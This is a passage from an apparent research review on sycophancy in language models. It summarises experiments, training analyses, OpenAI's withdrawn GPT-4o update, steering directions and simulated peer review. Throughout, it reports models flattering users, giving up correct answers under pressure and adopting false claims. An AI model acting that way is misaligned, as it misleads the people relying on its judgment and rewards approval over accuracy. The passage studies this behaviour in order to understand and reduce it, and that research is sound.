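The tests covered judgments about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find it acceptable. The table shows the average log-odds changes when the researchers asked each model directly for a probability. The last column shows how the user's extra effect would change a probability of 0.50.

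| Model | Effect of a third person's opinion | Extra effect of the user's | 0.50 would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

The extra effect of the user's opinion was statistically significant in every model, but tiny in the last two. GPT-4o-mini shows why the comparison with a stranger's opinion matters. Its total shift from no opinion to the user's opinion was 0.40, and an ordinary sycophancy test would have attributed all of it to the user. But about four-fifths of that shift also occurred when the opinion came from a stranger.

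However, subtracting the third person's effect may remove too much, because part of that effect could also be sycophancy. *BASIL* notes that mentioning only one outside opinion hints at what the user thinks. The user's opinion may also deserve a different weight from that of a stranger known only by a first name.

A more serious problem is that the normative metric gives the user's opinion no weight, because the value from Bayes' rule takes account only of the evidence. If the user knows something about negotiations, the correct answer should be higher than 0.57 after the user gives an opinion.

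This also affects the finding that sycophancy increases error when a model had already moved too far. Raising an answer that is already too high must increase the error, so the finding is true almost by definition. When a model had moved too little, the user's opinion often pushed it closer to the Bayesian answer by accident. For GPT-4o-mini, the error rose by 0.097 when the model had moved too far and fell by 0.104 when it had moved too little, for a net change of −0.012.

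The models were also inconsistent before anyone expressed an opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5's error was 0.269 when the user gave no opinion and 0.273 when the user gave one, so most of its failure to follow Bayes' rule had nothing to do with pleasing the user.

### The same claim from a more credible source

Shapira and colleagues varied the source much more widely and tested newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna). They took questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the claim tempting, they picked the wrong option that another model found most plausible. The claim came from the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool.

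All of these sources led models to adopt wrong answers. Experts and reference works had much more influence than the user, and the user had somewhat more than the friend. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their minds usually sided with the source.

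An agent that weighs reliability should behave roughly this way, although the results don't show that the agent gives each source the right amount of weight. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that models yield mainly to please the user.

Another experiment tested whether models defer because they expect the user to see their answer. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both conditions. To check that the models understood who would see the answer, the researchers added a points game in which the best move depended on this. The result suggests that models defer even when they don't expect the user to see the answer, but training on human approval could still have created the habit.

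Shapira and colleagues see sycophancy as one case of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which a model revises its answers based on what is in the prompt. On this view, a sycophantic model gives too much weight to the user's unsupported claims through the same process that lets it accept a correction.

If so, suppressing one behaviour should weaken the other. The researchers first tried instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. These also made models less willing to adopt a reliable source's answer, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 in the four newer models).

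The researchers then changed some of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each model has billions. The researchers estimated which weights most supported yielding to the user, excluded those that seemed important for ordinary answers, and set 1,000 of the remaining candidates to zero. On new questions, Llama then yielded to the user's opinion 38% of the time instead of 57%, and its scores on most general tests barely changed.

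Llama also responded less to reliable sources, even though the researchers had used no such sources to select the weights. When Llama had first answered wrongly and a reliable source gave the right answer, its log-odds for that answer rose by 6.14 before the change and 2.86 after it. When the source gave a wrong answer, the rise fell from 6.49 to 3.88. Llama therefore lost more useful updating than harmful updating. Qwen lost more of the harmful kind, so the balance may depend on the model.

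The two behaviours overlap only partially. When the researchers reselected 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%. Some mechanism may therefore be specific to users, and an intervention might be able to target it more precisely.

Another reason for caution is that the models could return only an option letter, so they had no space to work through the question and check the claim. An agent that can reason before it answers may be better at telling good corrections from bad ones.

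Opus 5's refusal to follow reliable sources may also be more reasonable than it seems. A model that usually gets such questions right has little reason to defer to a source that is right 90% of the time. Opus 5 had answered half of these questions incorrectly, but it could not identify which half.

### Resisting bad criticism without losing the good

Reducing the number of concessions is only helpful if most of the criticism is bad. Let *g* be the share of criticisms that are sound, *a* the share of sound criticisms that an agent accepts, and *b* the share of unsound ones that it accepts. Then

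share of correct decisions = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *b*)

Suppose a compliant artist accepts 90% of sound criticisms and 70% of unsound ones, while a stubborn artist accepts 30% and 10%. Each accepts sound criticisms 20 percentage points more often than unsound ones, so they are equally good at telling the two apart. If half of the mentor's criticisms are sound, each artist makes the right decision 60% of the time. With a good mentor, whose criticisms are sound 80% of the time, the compliant artist is right 78% of the time and the stubborn one 42%. With a mentor whose criticisms are sound only 20% of the time, the compliant artist is right 42% of the time and the stubborn one 78%.

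An instruction such as "don't give in to the user" may only turn a compliant agent into a stubborn one that rejects good criticism along with bad. A developer who measures only how often the agent accepts bad criticism might then see the rate fall from 70% to 10% and think the problem was nearly solved. The agent has improved only if the gap between its acceptance rates for good and bad criticism has grown, so the developer has to measure both.

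Training can apparently widen this gap. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared models trained only to resist wrong answers, only to accept right ones, or to do both. On a test with equal amounts of good and bad persuasion, models trained only to resist largely lost the ability to accept good persuasion. Training only for acceptance generally had the opposite effect. Training for both gave the best overall accuracy.

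The balanced method also helped when Llama 3.1 70B worked in a team with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, the team's accuracy depended on which model spoke first, much as Xu and colleagues found in their debates. With balanced training, the team did well in either order. These tests had correct answers, though, which made it clear when a model should yield. Training examples would be much harder to assemble where there is no correct answer to check against, as when an artist is right to ignore a mentor.

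*BASIL* offers a training method that doesn't need correct answers. In one version, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on those of its own probabilities that best followed Bayes' rule. When they asked the model directly for probabilities, the extra effect of the user's opinion, compared with a third person's, fell from 1.16 to 0.12 after training. But this gap shrank partly because the effect of a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The total effect of adding the user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78.

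### Correct feedback that goes unused

Models can also fail to improve when the criticism is right. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten chances to correct a wrong answer. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained what had gone wrong. A filter removed the final answer from its comments so that the model being tested couldn't copy it.

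The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models. They usually improved quickly over the first two to four attempts, then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15–25% below that level. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after the feedback had ruled them out.

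Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME when it received detailed comments, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. This is good evidence that the content of criticism can improve a model's work.

For the two Claude models, the researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to classify the errors that remained after all ten attempts. On four tests, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance" and most of the rest to poor feedback. These percentages leave out every mistake that the feedback had already fixed, so they don't show that the models rejected most good feedback. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 100% figure there covers a small number of errors.

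"Resistance" may be the wrong word for some of these failures. The category includes any failure to apply clear and accurate feedback, so a model that fully accepted a correction but then made another mistake would count as resistant. In one task, models had to multiply numbers under unfamiliar hexadecimal rules, and none exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts. Inability seems a more likely explanation than stubbornness.

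Jiang and colleagues looked for other causes but found none. Models were not noticeably more resistant to feedback when they had been confident in their first answer, when the subject was familiar, or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Making a model generate 25 answers and discarding those it had already tried improved the results, but not enough to reach the target.

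Kim and Khashabi also tested three of these Llama models, in experiments that found models too ready to accept a user's rebuttal. The two results are compatible because the feedback differed. When a user says "The answer should be C", the model only has to repeat the answer it was given. Jiang and colleagues left the answer out of their feedback, so the model had to work out what followed from the criticism.

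An artist agent may well have the same two weaknesses. It can copy "Use some green" into its next description, whether or not that is good advice. "The composition is predictable" may be better criticism, but the artist has to work out how to fix the problem. An agent could therefore agree with every comment and still mainly follow the advice that was easiest to copy.

### Revising alone or after reading others

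An agent that gets criticism also gets another chance to work on the problem and more text to read. Either could change its answer, even if the criticism had no influence. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these effects using teams of ten identical agents that revised their answers over three rounds and then voted.

In one condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer. In another, it also read the reasoning of the other nine agents. In a third, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. The table shows the teams' accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, and on selected difficult questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

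| Model and test | Revising alone | With unrelated reasoning | With peers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

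In every row, agents did better when they revised alone than when they read their peers' reasoning, though the differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. Reading the peers' reasoning used two to three times as much text.

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard shows why it is useful to test agents with unrelated reasoning. Agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers, but much of this apparent deference was probably confusion caused by a longer prompt. Accuracy fell by 17 points when the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, and the peers' actual reasoning accounted for a further drop of about 11 points.

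Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that agents adopted the most common peer answer up to 85.5% of the time (for Qwen on MMLU), which they call "modal sycophancy". That figure is hard to interpret because identical agents tend to agree anyway. On the same questions, agents reached 81.7% agreement when they revised alone and 90.1% when they read one another, and this difference is a better guide to the peers' influence.

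Peer influence did not always harm the individual agent. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents that read their peers' responses dropped 6.9% of their correct answers but fixed 18.8% of their wrong ones. The team still did worse than its members working alone, perhaps because agents also fix mistakes without help. All three models are small and the agents had no assigned roles, so teams with larger models or more varied agents might gain more from one another.

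A similar control would work well for simulated artists, with one artist receiving a critique of somebody else's painting. If that artist thanked the mentor as warmly and changed its style as much as artists who received critiques of their own paintings, the content of the criticism could hardly be the reason.

### Whether newer models yield less

Many of these models are old or small, and there is some evidence that the best models have since become harder to sway. Citing recent benchmark results, Wang (2026) states in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* that sycophancy has weakened in the newest models. In that benchmark, *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (November 2025) gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once in a neutral form and once with a false claim attributed to an expert, such as an experienced physician.

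GPT-4 chose the expert's wrong answer 80% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-5 and at most 11% for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 80% figure slightly overstates GPT-4's deference, but the contrast is still large. GPT-4 switched from a correct answer to the expert's wrong one on 54% of all questions, and the rest of the 80% were questions it had already got wrong.

Size and general ability probably explain part of the difference. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the expert 79% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter model 40%. A model is also probably less likely to follow a mistaken expert on a question it can easily answer.

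Results from 2026 don't show a steady decline. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time. Even if it accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least 56% of the wrong ones, compared with the 11% or less that Celebi and colleagues reported for Sonnet 4.5.

The tests differ too much to conclude that Sonnet became more sycophantic. Celebi and colleagues asked for an explanation along with the answer, while Shapira and colleagues allowed only a letter, used harder questions and chose especially plausible wrong options. But the newer result shows that a recent model can still yield readily in some conditions. Claude Opus 5, another recent model from the same company, yielded far less often in the same test.

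Wang's own experiment also qualifies the trend. Six GPT-6 and Claude models raised an estimate in 25% of cases when a senior colleague called it too low without giving evidence, and in 4% of cases when asked only to confirm or revise it.

Celebi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for improvement, but they tested only false claims, so GPT-5's 4% could reflect good judgment or a general unwillingness to accept others' claims. Adding correct claims on questions that GPT-5 gets wrong would help distinguish the two.

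## What training and model internals show about the cause

Changing the prompt or the feedback shows when a model yields, but not why. Researchers have looked for the cause in training, in the model's internal activity while it plays a role, and in the text that accumulates in its prompt. These causes can act together. For example, training could leave a model inclined to agree, a novice role could strengthen that inclination, and each concession could stay in the prompt and make the next one more likely.

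### What human raters reward

The usual explanation is training on human preferences. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. In each pair, a crowdworker had picked the more helpful response. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features.

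Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. But no single feature changed the probability of a rater's choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model behind Claude 2, which had learned to predict such choices and scored responses during training. They had it score replies to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. A persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison gave the sycophantic reply an advantage, because it was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a preference model, while the correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45%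 of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

The effects on behaviour were mixed. When the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, those responses deferred less to users' suggested answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 repeated more of users' mistakes and tailored its feedback more to their preferences. It was already sycophantic when that stage began, so Sharma and colleagues thought earlier training had probably contributed.

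In a 2026 analysis of three preference datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues considered whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but for invalid moral or interpersonal claims it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters' preference for agreement evidently depends a good deal on who they are and what they are asked to do.

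Such analyses show what raters prefer, but not what a model learns from their choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this learning, using a language model as the rater. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated rater favour sycophancy. Claude Opus then wrote grading criteria for each value. The instructions it received didn't mention sycophancy, but its criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

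Copies of Llama 3.2 3B trained on criteria that emphasised one of 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on criteria that emphasised the opposite. The rate was higher for every value than for its opposite. This is good evidence that grading criteria can cause sycophancy, but the effect was only three percentage points in one small model, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

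### The update OpenAI withdrew

A failure in a released product also points to rewards based on approval as a cause. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

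OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also reported that memory of the user had made the problem worse in some cases. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

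OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted the users.

This account fits the view that people reward agreement, but it also implies that a different reward can restrain sycophancy. OpenAI gave no measurements for each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. More generally, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, notes that it is often unclear whether an increase in sycophancy comes from the learned reward, the method of optimising for it, or both.

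### Agreement before preference training

If preference training creates sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic during that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After pre-training, a model can only continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example responses, and preference training comes next. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, also went through a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

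The tests measured how often models abandoned correct answers after a rebuttal, sided with a user's stated opinion, and showed social sycophancy, which includes validating the user and avoiding direct advice. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Test and model | Pre-training | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
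| Rebuttal, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

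Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Social sycophancy had mostly appeared by the end of fine-tuning. Models abandoned correct answers most often after pre-training alone, before they had learned to act as assistants, so that behaviour may have little to do with approval-seeking. OLMo's largest increase in siding with opinions came in its final training stage, which rewarded checkable answers.

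These results show when the habit appears, but they don't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. Language models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples. The smaller models could therefore have learned to please people by imitating models that had been rewarded for it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence, and larger models may also behave differently.

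Later training seems to have reduced some kinds of agreement more than others. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that newer models are more likely to resist a user who confidently seeks agreement. But all 45 models tested agreed more when the user sounded tentative than when the wording was neutral, by 19.6 points on average. A current model could therefore be more likely to give in to a mentor who wonders whether the painting might need a little green than to one who insists on it.

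### A direction for sycophancy

Examining a model's internals is another way to look for the cause. For every fragment of text a model processes, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for sycophantic responses tend to lie to one side of those for other responses, the average difference between the two groups gives a direction associated with sycophancy.

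In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the search for such directions. Their method, as *Playing Devil's Advocate* describes it, turns a description of a trait into contrasting responses and filters them. *Steering at the Source* (2026) shows how system prompts can create the contrast, with one set beginning "You are a Sycophancy assistant" and another beginning "You are a helpful assistant". The direction and its use are then simple to write down:

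*v* = average activations for sycophantic responses − average activations for neutral responses

steered activations = original activations + α × *v*

A positive α pushes the model towards sycophancy and a negative α pushes it away, without any change to the prompt. Chen and colleagues found they could use these directions both to monitor a trait and to change how strongly a model expressed it.

Yang and colleagues extracted a similar direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's opinion. They tested it on 20 prompts from users with plausible but misguided beliefs and had another model score the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 100.

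| Model | Direction subtracted | Unchanged | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

With so few prompts, some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. The large increases in two models are good evidence that activity along this direction can cause sycophantic responses.

A novice role may not work this way. Researchers find the sycophancy direction by using prompts that openly ask for a sycophant, so such prompts move the activations along it almost by definition. The prompt "You are a novice who wants to succeed" might move them much less, or in another direction.

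*Playing Devil's Advocate* gives some reason to think that roles can affect agreement through a direction other than the sycophancy direction. It steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with directions for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had found by comparing each model in the role with its default assistant. On average, steering toward three critical roles achieved 68% of the reduction in sycophancy that a purpose-built sycophancy direction achieved in Gemma, and 98% in Qwen. But the role directions were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy direction, so researchers who monitor only that direction, as they normally would, could miss a role's effect. The Qwen result is less certain, since random directions also reduced agreement in that model, perhaps because any disturbance does.

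Models may also learn to play characters and to be agreeable from the same training examples. Yang and colleagues measured how far each training dataset pointed along the sycophancy direction. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from supervised fine-tuning, and datasets about personas tended to score higher than others. However, the highest-scoring examples were full of words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone. It also doesn't show what a model learned from any dataset.

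### Agreement, concession and praise as separate signals

A single direction for sycophancy could combine several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* looked for separate directions for three of them: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. The main tests used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model had already answered correctly, so ignorance couldn't explain why it accepted a false claim.

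In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The model seems to represent agreement first, and whether the claim is true only in later layers. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

The researchers then used steering to test whether the model used these directions separately. Steering towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the most affected other behaviour changed by about one point. It didn't make the model reject the user's true claims, as it probably would have if the direction simply encoded falsehood. Smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families showed similar separation.

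Earlier studies could still steer "sycophancy" as a whole because a direction averaged from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour. An artist agent's thanks to a mentor and its decision to repaint could likewise have different internal causes, so an intervention that removed the thanks might not change the decision.

But the separation varies between models. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions were more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 3 12B. *Gotta Catch them all* found that, without a persona prompt, a model's activations were closest to a conflict-avoiding kind of sycophancy, while its responses looked more like a socially agreeable kind. Reading an agent's replies may therefore not be enough to tell which kind is at work.

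When Shapira and colleagues disabled weights that supported yielding to the user, Llama also became less responsive to reliable sources, so developers may not be able to remove deference without weakening sound updating. This result is compatible with the steering experiments, in which genuine agreement meant confirming something the model already knew. Shapira and colleagues instead tested whether a model would accept a correction when it was wrong. An artist agent needs that ability to benefit from criticism, but no one has shown that the ability has its own direction.

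### Rereading earlier concessions

A model's own words can also influence it, as when an artist agent in *Creative Agents* rereads its promise to follow the mentor. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) tests a very small version of this effect by placing either "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn, in otherwise identical conversations, and then asking a different question. The model was not told to be consistent, but the earlier answer still shifted the odds of the next one. Each model represented the commitment along a single internal direction shared across topics, though the effect of that commitment on the next answer depended on the model's size and training. An agent could therefore be influenced by its own concessions even if the critic said nothing more. However, a survey answer is a much weaker commitment than a promise to change one's style, and the experiment had no critic,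 so it did not test whether a model moves towards a critic's views.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested longer exchanges without assigned characters. They asked models for their views on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had pairs of models debate them for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. When the other model instead tried to persuade it by supplying information, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases.

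The models also had to choose actions that implied a view. After the debates, each model changed its choices in about 40% of cases. In the persuasion experiments, stated views mostly shifted early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

These figures aren't rates of sycophancy, because some arguments may have justified a change of mind, and some answers might have changed if the researchers had just asked the question again. The design also can't separate the influence of a model's own earlier statements from that of its opponent's.

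Another test by Geng and colleagues suggests that the general slant of a text can matter more than its specific arguments. Grok 4 changed its answers to 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts. In a smaller test, the researchers hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, but the shifts didn't consistently shrink. Their method chose sentences close in meaning to the question, so it may have missed relevant arguments that were worded differently. They say the mechanism remains unclear.

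A long conversation may change a model's internal representations more than a role description does. Sturgeon and colleagues found that asking a model to play a historical figure barely changed which statements it internally represented as true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that statements represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. These changes affected information relevant to the conversation, while representations of general facts mostly stayed the same.

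*The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some evidence against accumulation. It tracked how close models stayed to their default assistant character and found that their position depended most on the latest user message, rather than on where they had been before. Creative writing in a particular voice tended to move them away from that character. An artist agent receives a new critique and another request to speak as the artist in every round, so drift that seems to come from its memory could instead be a repeated response to similar prompts.

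### User profiles and long conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, a paper from researchers at MIT and Penn State, provides more realistic evidence. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions. Each student made 90 queries on average, in a conversation of about 34,000 tokens.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from forum posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, or with a short memory profile that a model had generated from that conversation. The table shows the sycophancy rate without context and the estimated change from adding context, in percentage points.

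| Model | No context | Full conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

In three models, a short profile had a far greater effect than the conversation it summarised. The prompt with the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. Llama's figures are less reliable because the researchers excluded contexts that made it produce gibberish.

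Synthetic conversations with no personal details also raised sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The tests used different models and questions, so it is unclear whether length alone makes a model more agreeable.

The two studies agree more closely about profiles. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, placing a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, while somebody else's profile had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The average increase fell to 2.4 points when the long technical conversation came between the profile and the question. If summaries of an artist's past replies work similarly, their place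 in the prompt could matter as much as their content. But these profiles described the user, whereas an artist's memory describes the artist. Neither study tested an agent that reread its own concessions.

### Dividing the drift among the causes

No study appears to have measured how much of an artist agent's drift comes from its training, its role and its memory. Researchers could run the same art simulation on copies of an open model, such as Tülu 3, from before and after preference training. Each copy would play a novice in some runs and have no role in others. Its memory would contain its own earlier replies, nothing, or the replies of an artist who had argued with the mentor. The last condition would show whether the memory's content matters or only its presence. The mentor would have to give the same comments in every run, because if it responded to the paintings, its advice would soon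 differ between runs.

Even this experiment might not give each cause a definite share. Suppose that after ten rounds an agent with neither a novice role nor a memory has moved 0.05 of the way to the mentor's view. With only the role it moves 0.15, with only the memory 0.10, and with both 0.50. The role alone adds 0.10 and the memory alone adds 0.05. The remaining 0.30 occurs only when an agent in the novice role can reread its earlier concessions, so it can't be assigned to either cause alone. A designer could prevent that part of the movement by removing either the role or the memory.

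## Simulated reviewers and judges under pressure

In the simulations of artists, the artist yielded to the mentor's judgment. In peer review, the reviewer who judges the work also receives feedback when the author replies, and may then change the score. The reviewer should raise the score if the author corrects a misreading or supplies a missing result, but not because the author sounds sure.

### The stages of a simulated review

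*AgentReview* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) simulated the whole peer-review process with GPT-4 agents as reviewers, authors and area chairs, who oversee the reviewing and decide which papers to accept. It used 523 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2020 and 2023. The simulation has five stages, and agents can give in during most of them.

1. *First score.* Three reviewers read the paper separately and rate it from 1 to 10. They haven't seen one another's opinions, so these scores are the best record of what each reviewer thought alone.
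2. *Rebuttal.* The author answers each review, and can yield by admitting to faults that the paper doesn't have.
3. *Discussion and final score.* The area chair asks the reviewers to reconsider their ratings in light of the rebuttals. A reviewer can yield to the author, to the other reviewers, or simply to the request to reconsider.
4. *Meta-review.* The area chair writes a summary, and can adopt the reviewers' opinions without checking them.
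5. *Decision.* The area chair accepts three or four papers out of every ten. Because of this quota, an equal rise in every score changes no decisions.

### How scores converged in AgentReview

Jin and colleagues varied the reviewers' knowledge, commitment and intentions through their role descriptions. For example, the prompt for an irresponsible reviewer calls its reviews "superficial and hastily done". The baseline used three reviewers with none of these traits, and the other settings below replaced one of them. The spread is the standard deviation of the ratings.

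| Panel | First average | Final average | First spread | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.05 | 5.11 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| One knowledgeable reviewer | 5.00 | 5.05 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| One unknowledgeable reviewer | 4.85 | 4.99 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| One irresponsible reviewer | 4.75 | 4.82 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| One malicious reviewer | 4.42 | 4.37 | 1.18 | 1.01 |

The spread of scores in the baseline fell by 27.2%, which Jin and colleagues attribute to pressure to conform. That was a drop of only 0.06 points, because the three reviewers were copies of the same model and hardly disagreed at the start. The design also can't show what changed the reviewers' scores, since they had both read the rebuttals and heard from one another before giving their final scores.

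The mixed panels provide better evidence that reviewers influenced one another. On panels with one malicious reviewer, the two normal reviewers lowered their average from 5.07 to 4.93, whereas panels of three normal reviewers had raised theirs slightly. The malicious reviewer's average rose from 3.13 to 3.25. When all three reviewers were malicious, their average fell from 3.53 to 3.36.

Removing both the rebuttal and the discussion left 86% of decisions the same. Jin and colleagues suggest that reviewers stick to their first impressions, but they also point out that all papers may gain about equally from a rebuttal, which would leave the ranking unchanged. If so, a reviewer that yields to every author does no visible harm under a quota, but it would if only some authors pushed back.

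The area chairs' roles mattered more. A chair told to mostly ignore the reviewers agreed with the baseline decision on 69% of papers. A "conformist" chair, told to mostly follow them, agreed on 82%, as did a chair told to combine their opinions with its own. The baseline is only another simulation, so agreement with it doesn't show that the conformist chair made good decisions.

### Rebuttals without new evidence

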